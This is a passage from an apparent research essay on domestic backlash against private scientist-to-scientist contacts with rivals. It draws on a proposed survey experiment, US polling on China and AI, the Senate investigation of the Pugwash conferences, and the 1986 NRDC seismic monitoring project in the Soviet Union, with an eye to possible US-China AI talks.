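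A dovish president might sign a treaty that the rival is going to break, so the signature does little to reassure legislators. They can look instead to colleagues who specialise in defence. The president can win over one of these specialists with a side payment, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. If the specialist is hawkish enough, the endorsement convinces other legislators even when they know about the payment.

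The cases fit reasonably well. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their arms treaties ratified. Barack Obama secured the New START treaty by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II, in exchange for higher defence spending, until a series of crises changed how Americans saw the Soviet Union and made the concessions required too great.

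The study covers only four treaties, and both hawkish presidents were Republicans while both dovish ones were Democrats. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisan bias can look the same in their model. A Republican senator who held out against Obama might have distrusted Russia or wanted to deny him a win.

Still, the argument changes what a researcher should look for, because backlash might make talks with China politically harder without stopping them. One possible sign would be a dovish president who opened AI talks while tightening controls on chip exports to satisfy hawks in Congress. The hawks would have less leverage than over a treaty, since a president can start talks without a Senate vote. Endorsements from hawkish legislators who know the subject would help most, but some of them are also among the people most likely to investigate scientists for meeting the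 Chinese.

### An experiment on private experts

No published experiment appears to vary whether private experts had met a rival state before officials did, or whether critics had attacked those experts. The closest experiments each cover a different part of the problem.

In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager ran a randomised experiment on a large national sample of US adults and found that a foreign leader's hostile rhetoric makes compromise less attractive. Public rhetoric can therefore make a settlement politically harder, but in this experiment it came from the rival, not from critics at home. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a choice experiment about the design of AI regulation, conducted in seven countries, including the United States and China. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that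 meant giving up some sovereignty, but the question was about other countries in general, not a rival.

An experiment on private experts would be fairly easy to design. Every respondent would read that a president wants to open talks with China on the risks of AI. Researchers would then assign each person at random to one of three versions of the story:

- the president's proposal, with no mention of earlier contact;
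- the same proposal, plus the information that American scientists and retired officers have been meeting Chinese counterparts for several years and have agreed on some definitions;
- the same proposal and meetings, plus an attack by members of Congress who accuse the Americans of helping China.

The difference in support between versions two and one is the effect of the groundwork, and the difference between versions three and two is the effect of the backlash. Comparing version three with version one would show whether a leader is better off with private contacts that came under attack than with none. Lower support in version three would mean that the backlash hurt the leader more than the groundwork helped.

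To test whether the earlier meetings give the president political cover, researchers would also include critics' attacks on the president's own proposal in half of the copies of each version. If the meetings do give cover, those attacks should do less damage among people who have read about the meetings. Researchers could also vary whether the president is a hawk or a dove, and whether the scientists were known as sceptics of China or as longtime campaigners for cooperation.

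Researchers should ask respondents whether they support the talks and which subjects they would leave on the agenda. Otherwise the experiment would not detect any narrowing of the talks.

The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that about half of respondents support talks and that an attack on the experts lowers support by 5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

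n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each of the two groups. Political cover is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. To find out whether groundwork reduces the damage from criticism by 5 points, they would need about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,500 in all. That is over five times the size of the larger Arctic experiment. An effect of 10 points would need only a quarter as many, but there's no particular reason to expect the backgrounds of some scientists to matter that much to voters.

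A single interview also exaggerates the effect of an attack, because respondents answer minutes after reading about it, with nothing else competing for their attention. In real life they might miss the attack, hear a reply to it or forget it within a week. Interviewing the same people again two weeks later would help show whether the effect lasts, and adding a version in which a retired general defends the scientists would help show how a reply changes it, though the president in the scenario would still be hypothetical.

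Even a perfect survey experiment would test only one way that backlash could discourage engagement, in which leaders avoid talks because they fear voters. It couldn't measure whether scientists stop accepting invitations. Surveys of scientists and other data on them are better evidence for that.

### Opinion on dealing with China

Pollsters in 2025 and 2026 often asked Americans about China and about AI, but seldom, if ever, about talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI. The closest questions are about cooperation in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that runs its own yearly survey, reports that 57% of Americans favoured "friendly cooperation and engagement with China" in July 2026. Another 40% chose the alternative, which was to limit the growth of China's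 power.

Republicans were divided. Of those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 63% preferred to limit Chinese power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Since 61% of Republicans in the survey were MAGA supporters, at most about 45% of all Republicans can have favoured cooperation, compared with the 33% that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported a year earlier. Among Democrats, 72% of liberals and 64% of moderates and conservatives favoured cooperation in 2026.

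Democrats' support for cooperation with China had already risen by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, well before Trump, a hawk, met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. It therefore seems unlikely that Trump made cooperation respectable to them. The rise may have been partly a reaction against his tariffs, since 81% of Democrats opposed higher tariffs on Chinese goods. The Republican increase fits the idea of a hawk's advantage better, but most of Trump's own movement had not followed his turn towards engagement.

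The Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, commissioned a survey in June 2025, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). The survey asked whether the US government should work more closely with China's on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries. *Survey finds bipartisan support for Sino-US cooperation* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that 59% of Americans agreed, including 65% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

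In the same year, 63% of Republicans favoured working more closely with China in the Committee of 100's survey, while 33% favoured cooperation in the Chicago Council's. The most likely reason is that the Chicago Council made people choose between cooperating with China and limiting its power, while the Committee asked about cooperation on matters that affect both countries. The Committee has an interest in good relations, but its result isn't necessarily wrong. Many Republicans may be happy for officials to talk to China about shared problems while also wanting to hold China back, and AI talks could fit both wishes. The Chicago Council's question may be a better guide to how those Republicans would react once critics had described the talks as a gift to Beijing.

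The Committee of 100 survey also comes closest to measuring support for unofficial contact. Only 23% of Americans wanted to ban Chinese researchers from working at US institutions, including 34% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats. The parties had been almost level on official cooperation. If the pattern holds for dialogues, private contact could be the more partisan issue, which would make scientists easier targets than diplomats. But banning Chinese researchers from US jobs is much harsher than criticizing an American who attends a workshop in Beijing, and someone could easily oppose the ban and still dislike the workshop.

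Other surveys suggest that party differences depend on the purpose of the contact. The Chicago Council and the Brookings Institution, another think tank, jointly commissioned a survey between 25 September and 5 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that people in both parties considered avoiding a war with China very important. A majority of Democrats also considered cooperation on shared challenges such as climate change and arms control very important, while Republicans put more weight on remaining stronger than China. A leader could probably defend AI talks to both parties as a way to prevent accidental war, but would find it harder to defend them to Republicans as joint management of a technology.

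Hostility to China has weakened, but it remains widespread and partisan. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans had a favourable view of China in a March 2026 Pew survey, up from 14% in 2023. Republicans were about three times as likely as Democrats to call China an enemy (44% to 14%). In a poll for The Economist on 20–23 November 2026, 28% of Americans considered China an enemy and another 32% thought it unfriendly. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) gives results from the same poll, which is one of the few recent polls on an actual meeting of leaders, but some of the division may have been about Vladimir Putin rather than China.

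### Caution on AI and the fear of falling behind

Large majorities of Americans favour caution on AI, but support is apparently lower when a pollster spells out the possible drawbacks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about safety standards that slow development, which doesn't mention China. Fox News asked respondents to choose between care and staying ahead of countries like China. The polling firm Change Research went further in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) by raising the prospect of China taking the lead. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Politico's pollsters also asked about falling behind.

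| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% in favour, 9% opposed |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
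| Politico poll in Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down and potentially falling behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

The pattern is suggestive at best, because the pollsters asked about different policies at different times, and some interviewed all adults while others interviewed only registered voters. If it holds, critics of AI talks may be much more persuasive when they can frame the debate around losing to China than when they have to argue against safety.

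None of these questions offered the option that talks are meant to create, in which both countries slow down or adopt the same safeguards and neither falls behind. An American who rejects a slowdown because China would pull ahead might accept one that China had also agreed to, or might not trust China to keep its word. These polls can't distinguish between those two positions, which matters a great deal for predicting the backlash to an agreement.

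Americans also care less about the race than politicians' speeches might suggest. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the June survey by the Pew Research Center, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

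Although 43% gave that answer overall, the share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Age groups differed even more, with 56% of people aged 65 and over thinking American leadership that important, compared with 26% of those under 30. A politician who attacks contact with Chinese AI scientists is therefore addressing a real constituency, which is older and more Republican than the country as a whole.

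### Voters and the people who attack

Few voters are likely to follow unofficial engagement with rival states closely. Only 42% of Americans were following news about relations with China when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). In El Baz and Bach's *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (2026), 40% said they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits. Even a major arms control agreement may go almost unnoticed. In a December 2010 survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, taken just before the Senate voted on New START, a majority supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it.

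Low attention could make backlash either weaker or stronger. A leader has little to fear from voters who never hear about a meeting. But if voters first hear about it through a political attack, they have no earlier opinion to weigh against the criticism, and majority support for "cooperation" might not last. The polls can't show which happens more often, because they measure people's opinions and not whether those opinions would change their votes.

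Leaders sometimes respond to public opinion on a rival. According to the paper on the Arctic experiments, public opinion seems to have encouraged the Eisenhower administration to answer Soviet overtures in the 1950s. To check whether the results would have differed among political elites, the paper also looks at respondents who resembled elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics. With few exceptions, these respondents reacted to the stories much as everyone else did.

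That is some reassurance about using ordinary adults to study how officials think. It is less useful for studying the people who drive backlash, who are not a random sample of the well-educated. A senator worried about a Republican primary has more reason to care about the MAGA supporters who want to limit Chinese power than about the 57% of all Americans who favour cooperation. Commentators need only an audience, and donors don't have to please anyone. A friendly national majority also does little to protect a scientist whose university is nervous about one hostile letter from a committee chairman.

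## The US Senate's investigation of the Pugwash conferences, 1960–1964

From 1957 the Pugwash conferences let American and Soviet scientists regularly discuss nuclear weapons in private. A Senate subcommittee spent several years attacking these meetings. Historians have since studied the participants' letters, meeting minutes and government files. Their work shows how people responded to attacks on real contacts with a rival, which survey experiments can't do.

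The conferences grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell launched in 1955 with Albert Einstein's support, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the dangers of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020), the organisers wanted to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public. They soon put most of their effort into small private meetings, now called Track II meetings. In his chapter on the United States in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), Paul Rubinson counts nine of the first eleven conferences as dealing with a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the discussion was about how to detect violations, a problem that private American scientists took up again in the 1980s with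 a seismic project in the Soviet Union.

Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, paid for the first two conferences and held the first at his own lodge. He was also friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and enjoyed publicity. In 1958 he said on national television that American domestic surveillance was worse than Hitler's, and the chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena. Most newspapers took Eaton's side on free speech, and the subpoena never arrived. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd threatened him with the Logan Act over a tour of Eastern Europe, and Eaton rebuked Dodd in a speech in Prague. Eaton was rich and had his own press office, so he had less to lose than the scientists he paid for.

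### The Pauling subpoena

Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, often presided over the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee in place of its chairman, James Eastland. The subcommittee's first target among the Pugwash scientists was Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who attended four of the conferences between 1958 and 1962. The inquiry concerned his petition to the United Nations for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, which was separate from Pugwash. The petition was signed by 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). Pauling told reporters that the subpoena concerned "Communist participation in, or support of, a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing", as The Press reported in *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (1960).

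On 21 June 1960 the subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had helped circulate the petition. FAS reported that he was willing to name the Americans he had asked to circulate it, but considered the names of people living abroad irrelevant to any lawful inquiry. He also feared that the subcommittee would use the names for reprisals. According to Time's *He Believes*, his refusal risked a charge of contempt of Congress because he had appealed to his conscience and not to a constitutional privilege.

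Dodd defended the inquiry in a newspaper article, *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960). He accepted that most signatories had acted in good faith and that Pauling had every right to petition. He wrote that the subcommittee only wanted to know whether Communists had taken a substantial part in organising the petition. It had asked for the original signatures and the letters that came with them. It wanted the originals because Pauling had filed typed lists with the United Nations. Dodd thought that people who organise a public petition have no claim to anonymity. He called the talk of reprisals preposterous because many Americans, and to some extent the administration, shared Pauling's views on testing.

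Some of this was reasonable, since anyone who receives a typed list of 11,000 names may want to see the signatures. But even if the subcommittee took no action, a scientist named in such a hearing could suffer if an employer or funder read about it, and Dodd's assurance did not prevent that.

Pauling went to court to block the order. A federal district court refused because it held that judges could not review the order, an appeals court also turned him down, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. On 11 October he appeared before the subcommittee for four hours and again refused to comply. The subcommittee released him from the subpoena and adjourned without deciding whether to seek a contempt citation. *Pro-Soviet Bias* (The Press, 1961) reports that in March 1961 the subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and alleged that Communists had exploited the petition.

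The case made other Pugwash scientists cautious about Pauling. The committee that ran the conferences happened to begin a three-day meeting in London on the day of the subcommittee's order. Its Soviet member, Aleksandr Topchiev, asked for a message of solidarity with Pauling, but the committee did not issue one. When it met again in September, the committee still thought a message inappropriate, and it went on to discuss whether Pauling's presence at the next conference would bring bad publicity.

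### Withdrawals from the Moscow conference

The next conference was to be in Moscow, the first in a Communist country. The organisers planned it for April 1960 but put it off because too few suitable Americans had accepted. They wanted people who were sympathetic to Pugwash and on good terms with their government. The conference was rescheduled for September, but several Americans who had accepted the new date withdrew over the summer. Joseph Rotblat, the London physicist who coordinated the conferences, postponed it again until after the US presidential election.

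Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who already advised the White House, explained the withdrawals to his Soviet and British colleagues on 10 September. Sachse reports from the minutes that American scientists did not dare go to Moscow during the campaign because "they might be attacked at home." This is close to what the chilling claim predicts, since people withdrew after accepting an invitation and a colleague said in a private meeting that they feared domestic attack.

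It's less clear whether the attack they feared had anything to do with the Senate. The subcommittee's report on Pugwash was still eight months away. In May the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris had collapsed. On 19 May Khrushchev kept his plane waiting at a Paris airport to chat with Eaton in front of the cameras, and in July Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Pauling's hearing came between these two events. Any of this could have made a trip to Moscow look unwise, and the minutes don't show which events mattered.

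Many scientists had also been reluctant before 1960. When Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire about Pugwash, 17.5% said they did not want to be involved in anything political. In a survey by Eugene Rabinowitch, the Russian-born biophysicist who led the American group, 13 of 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions. These people had stayed away out of conviction or lack of interest, so a count of absent scientists would overstate how many were intimidated.

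Sachse suggests that a conference in April might have cleared up technical disagreements about verifying a test ban and perhaps helped the Paris summit succeed. That seems optimistic, since the summit broke down over the spy plane. The delay may even have made the meeting more useful, because by the time it opened at the end of November, John F. Kennedy had won the election, and two of the Americans in Moscow, Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, were about to become presidential advisers.

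After the Moscow meeting, Wiesner reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In a 1987 letter, he recalled that his Pugwash contacts with Soviet scientists were very important to him in government. This is a good example of transfer, in which information and a person, rather than a text, passed into government. Still, Wiesner was judging his own work 27 years later, and his access to government did not depend on the Moscow meeting, since he had reported to Eisenhower's advisers on an earlier conference in 1958. The official test-ban talks had also been under way in Geneva since 1958, so Pugwash at most helped to keep them going.

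### The 15 conclusions of 1961

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee released its 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash conferences*, in May 1961. FAS printed all of the analysis's 15 conclusions in a newsletter, and they fall into five groups.

| Subject | What the subcommittee's staff concluded |
|---|---|
| Sponsors and money (3 conclusions) | Some of the founders had supported Communist causes or shown lasting hostility to the United States, and one was a leading French Communist. Eaton, an open sympathiser with Soviet policy, had made the conferences possible. |
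| Soviet delegates (4) | The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which was under party discipline, chose them. They had far more political and military experience than the Americans, sought ideological leadership and pressed for unanimity. |
| American participants (3) | They did not understand how the Communist Party controlled Soviet science. The Soviet government flattered some of them with honours, and the general tenor of the meetings was to weaken their will to resist Soviet aggression. |
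| Secrecy (1) | Khrushchev had received the full proceedings, but the American public had not. |
| Pressure on US policy (4) | The Soviet side used the conferences to discredit and change American nuclear policy, and to open doors for Communist countries that the United States did not recognise. The Communist press always reported on them favourably. |

Later archival work largely supports the staff's description of the Soviet delegates. They attended only with their leaders' permission, and sometimes because their leaders asked them to. Their interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, worked for the KGB, and his presence limited what they could say. The complaint about unanimity also had some basis. Years later the American physicist Alvin Weinberg recalled a conference at which the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully" pushed their own wording.

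The Americans wanted delegates with close ties to the Soviet leadership because the conferences could not serve as a channel to Moscow without them. The Soviet members did not always get their way, and in September 1960 they accepted American demands for private meetings and strict rules on publicity. The staff noted that their conclusion about pressure for unanimity might not apply to the Moscow conference, so part of the analysis was already out of date when it was published.

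The facts about the sponsors are also mostly right. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who had added the call for a conference to Russell's manifesto, was a Communist. The American organisers publicly acknowledged that Eaton had paid for three of the first five conferences, but wrote that he had never tried to influence the choice of participants, the discussions or the conclusions. They had an obvious motive to write that, but their private letters support it to some extent. From 1957 onwards, Rabinowitch complained to Rotblat that Eaton was seeking publicity, but did not complain that he was setting the agenda. Eaton affected how the public saw the conferences much more than what happened at them.

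The investigation's weakest conclusions were about the American participants, whom Dodd presented as unwitting dupes, much as critics in 2026 described Americans who met Chinese AI scientists. Rubinson points out that the analysis relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in leftist publications such as the Daily Worker, which could hardly show what the Americans understood. Several participants advised the White House. Rabinowitch spoke Russian, had edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for years, and wanted to recruit strategists from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with military clients. He would happily have held the private meetings without Pauling.

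However, some of the Americans took the risk of propaganda lightly. When the State Department complained in 1964 that the Soviets were exploiting the conferences, Bernard Feld, the physicist who then led the American group, replied that a small propaganda advantage seemed "a small price to pay" for access to influential Eastern European scientists. Feld's judgment may have been sensible, but it was unlikely to satisfy critics of the conferences.

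The charge of secrecy was accurate but misleading. The organisers kept the proceedings from the press but sent them to heads of government in general, not just to Khrushchev, a policy they called "private but not secret." They had planned private meetings from the start so that people could speak openly. Fear of attack at home gave the Americans another reason to avoid publicity, so the secrecy that critics complained about was partly a precaution against such criticism. Before the Moscow conference, Wiesner wanted as little publicity as possible without giving an impression of total secrecy.

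The charge of trying to pressure US policy applied to everyone involved, since influencing governments was one of the organisers' stated aims. Even if the analysis showed that the Soviets had tried to do this, that would not establish whether they gained more from it than the Americans did.

Dodd promoted the findings. According to a letter from Eaton (1961) to Russell and others, he denounced Pugwash on television in Eaton's home city of Cleveland in June 1961. Rubinson finds, however, that the analysis had no immediate effect on the American group. The first Pugwash conferences in the United States took place in Stowe, Vermont, later that year. Government advisers took part in Stowe or at two conferences in Britain in 1962. Among them was George Kistiakowsky, who as Eisenhower's science adviser had told Rabinowitch in 1960 that he doubted the value of the conferences. Kennedy sent greetings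 to the conferences. The British government, which had long suspected them of being Communist fronts, now backed them.

Official interest in Pugwash therefore grew in the two years after the main attack on it. The attack may still have done harm, since a sympathetic new administration could easily have outweighed its effect. Rubinson also thinks that the scientists' growing visibility among policymakers drew the critics' attention. If so, the conferences' growing influence may explain both the attack and the later official interest.

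### Breaking with Eaton

The American organisers made their biggest change, reducing Eaton's role, before the staff analysis appeared. In September 1960 newspapers reported Eaton's remark that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and his colleagues Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass replied in a published letter, which FAS reprinted. They thanked Eaton for his generosity but wrote that his increasingly controversial political role could put the scientists "in the wrong light." From then on he could attend only as a guest. They added that nobody had yet explored holding a conference in the United States, so the State Department could not have prevented one.

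This removed an easy target for critics, but the organisers lost staff support as well as money. Eaton's assistant Betty Royon and her staff had typed papers overnight, compiled proceedings and run a survey of 35,000 scientists. The organisers did without most of this help at a 1959 conference in Austria, and Rotblat blamed its disappointing results on poor organisation. For the Moscow conference, the committee decided to replace Royon with Pavlichenko, the KGB interpreter, a change that was meant to reassure American critics but put a Soviet intelligence officer in charge of the secretariat.

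The break also did not end public confusion, because the conferences kept the name of Eaton's village. Rabinowitch wanted to change it because he thought it put off American donors. The organisers eventually tried "Conferences on Science and World Affairs", but people kept calling them Pugwash.

Finding other money was difficult. In 1963 Feld's group wanted $50,000 a year, but in most years it managed on about half that. It approached about 30 foundations that year, and at least 22 of those approaches failed. Brown described the larger foundations in 1964 as "jittery and reluctant to help." Their reluctance could reflect the political backlash, but the foundations mostly gave ordinary reasons. The Rockefeller Foundation did not support conferences, and others had already committed their funds. In 1965 Feld wrote that most of the group's old supporters were spending their money on civil rights.

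The Ford Foundation is the clearest case of a funder reacting to politics. Around 1960 its representatives wanted the American group to replace its leaders with more "reliable" people, such as the biochemist Paul Doty. The group kept its leaders, and Ford paid for the Stowe conferences anyway. Ford turned down later requests for a while, but in 1965 and 1966 it was among the group's largest donors.

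The break with Eaton was never quite complete. The group's accounts for September 1962 include $1,200 from him, out of about $35,800. In 1967 a fundraiser asked Feld whether Eaton was still "untouchable", then asked Eaton for $10,000.

Moving closer to established institutions also exposed the group to the opposite accusation, that it had ties to the CIA. In 1967 newspapers revealed that the CIA had secretly funded many student, academic and labour organisations, and Pugwash scientists checked anxiously whether any of the money had reached them. Feld found no sign that it had. Pauling had claimed without evidence that the CIA gave Pugwash $100,000 in 1961, and Eaton complained that militant anti-communists, some with CIA ties, had taken over the conferences. Rubinson thinks the Americans worried more about this accusation than about being called Communist dupes, perhaps because it could make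 their foreign colleagues distrust them.

### The arms control agency's security rules

Four months after the staff analysis came out, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the first US agency devoted to the subject. Congress was evidently willing to give official negotiations a permanent staff despite strong opposition to contact with the Soviets. The administration had sent supporters to testify, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former NATO commander and several former secretaries of defence and state. Eisenhower wrote a letter in favour. Soldiers and officials, rather than Pugwash, thus provided the kind of political cover recommended in theories of hawks and doves.

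But Congress set strict security rules for the agency. The administration's bill would have let the agency's director set security requirements and choose whether the State Department, the Civil Service Commission or the FBI did the checks. According to FAS, both houses replaced this with a rule that the FBI must complete a full background investigation, covering loyalty as well as security, before anyone started work. The rule applied to employees, consultants and contractors, even those who would see nothing classified. The director could not let people start under an interim clearance. FAS acknowledged that the agency's work was highly sensitive but warned that the rule would cause delays and needless expense.

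The rule may have discouraged scientists with Soviet contacts from joining the agency. If so, it would have kept out some of the people best placed to bring knowledge from unofficial meetings into government. Proof would have to come from personnel files or records of declined job offers, and nobody seems to have looked for them.

There is also no clear link between the rule and the Pugwash inquiry. The timing fits, and FAS reported both in the same issue of its newsletter, but did not connect them. A record of a senator citing the staff analysis while arguing for FBI checks would be good evidence of a link. Without that, the inquiry looks like another product of the same political climate.

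Other events explain the rule at least as well. In September 1960 two mathematicians who had defected from the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, appeared at a press conference in Moscow. Two House committees held rival hearings on how the government vetted people with access to secrets, and Eisenhower called for a review. Congress was also debating whether students with federal loans should have to swear that they belonged to no subversive organisation. In spring 1961 leading Republicans were pressing the administration over the test-ban talks, and a columnist whom FAS cited traced more of the pressure to the Air Force and the munitions industry. Congress would probably have demanded strict vetting for a disarmament agency even without Pugwash.

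### From the Senate hearings to Johnson's refusal

The attacks on Pugwash resurfaced in 1963, when the Senate considered a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their country was planning new tests. The charge was awkward because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961. Wiesner had found his contacts with the Soviet scientists very useful inside the administration, but they had become a liability in the Senate.

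Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told senators that the treaty did not rest on trust, and he did not defend it by pointing to years of friendly meetings between scientists. This was probably wise, since most senators assumed the Soviets would cheat. But it means the most prominent unofficial dialogue of the period gave the administration little political cover when it needed some.

In May 1963 Dodd and Senator Hubert Humphrey, a well-known supporter of disarmament, sponsored a resolution in favour of banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and oceans. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. Dodd could evidently distrust private meetings with the Soviets and still support an official agreement with them, and his anti-communist record presumably made his support more persuasive.

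The best evidence that congressional criticism changed an official decision about Pugwash comes from 1964. That September, Doty and Wiesner cabled the White House from a conference in Czechoslovakia to ask for a greeting from President Lyndon Johnson, who had sent one to a conference in India earlier that year. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused, telling them that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of another official blessing. But a State Department official had given Bundy a different reason in a handwritten note. The official wrote that a message might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery."

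Rubinson doubts that Johnson had much to fear, because nobody mentioned Pugwash in the Congressional Record in 1963 or 1964. But the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee produced a second analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which reviewed the movement as of October 1964, a month after Johnson's refusal and a month before the election. It covered Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament, so the subcommittee had not dropped its original charge. The official who wrote the note may have known, or correctly guessed, that more criticism was coming.

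Johnson also took Dodd seriously. The two had been allies in the Senate, where Johnson had given Dodd his position on the subcommittee. Johnson said in 1965 that his presidency would be "destroyed" if Dodd attacked him as weak towards the Communists. He remembered how Republicans had treated Harry Truman after the Communist victory in China.

Still, an election can't explain why Johnson again refused to send a greeting in 1966, after winning by a landslide. By then he had other reasons to keep his distance. He wanted scientists to work on domestic problems, and many of them opposed the Vietnam War. The State Department was annoyed that a working group at the 1964 conference had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, its senior expert on the Soviet Union, told Feld that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies one-sidedly. The break was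 therefore partly a real disagreement about policy.

Feld tried to repair relations at a conference in Venice in 1965 by taking a more pro-government line than he otherwise would have, but Thompson complained again afterwards. The next conference, in Addis Ababa, was about science in developing countries, the kind of uncontroversial subject American officials had wanted Pugwash to discuss instead of disarmament. This narrower agenda did not win back official approval, and Johnson still sent no greeting.

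Pugwash had lost much of its access in Washington, but the American and Soviet governments went on to conclude further agreements without it. This is difficult to reconcile with a strong version of either the chilling claim or the groundwork claim.

The charge of Communist influence also persisted after the period when Pugwash mattered most. In 1967 a political scientist assessing the conferences for the American group warned that they could lose all value if people came to see them as a Communist front. He recommended speaking frankly to the Soviets about their speeches and confining polemics to the plenary sessions.

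In 1966, Y.T. Li, a colleague of Feld's, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld found the idea "extremely interesting" but expected the US government to oppose it, which he thought would deter funders such as Ford and Rockefeller. His only suggestion was to look for a host in France, Denmark, Romania or Canada. Rubinson could not establish whether the group ever met.

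## Private contacts with the Soviet Union, the PLO, Iran and Russia since the 1980s

Pugwash survived its critics, and the US and Soviet governments reached agreements with and without its involvement, but one dialogue can't show whether that was typical. Since the 1980s, private citizens have also monitored nuclear test sites in the Soviet Union, met PLO leaders when Israeli law forbade it, exchanged ideas with Iranian diplomats, and met Russia's foreign minister during the war in Ukraine. All of them faced resistance at home. The cases differ a good deal, so it helps to ask the same questions of each: who attacked the contact, what the attack changed, whether official talks followed, and whether officials used the unofficial work.

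### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, partly because, it said, nobody could verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that opposed testing, set out to show that seismologists could verify one. Its physicist Thomas Cochran first considered placing seismometers around the American test site in Nevada to detect tests the government kept secret. In Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would fund a scheme that seemed to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

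On 28 May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Neither party had much authority to do so. Before flying to Moscow, Cochran and NRDC's chairman had briefed the State Department, whose deputy secretary wrote back asking them to keep US policies in mind. They took the reply as permission. In Columbia University's *Interview with Christopher Paine* (2026), Paine, a congressional aide at the time, says that Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice president, signed without clearance from Mikhail Gorbachev or the Politburo. The Soviet leadership endorsed the agreement only on 9 July, in a decision reproduced in the National Security Archive's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). American researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R.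 Seismological Program*.

Foundations were much keener to fund this work than they had been to fund Pugwash. Cochran remembers leaving a meeting of funders just after the trip with half a million dollars from each of three foundations.

The project's main opponent was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Paine recalls that during a break in a hearing, Perle angrily asked whether American scientists were running around the Soviet Union without his knowledge. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), Perle criticised the project in public, but others in the executive branch quietly helped. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the Commerce Department quickly approved the export of the equipment.

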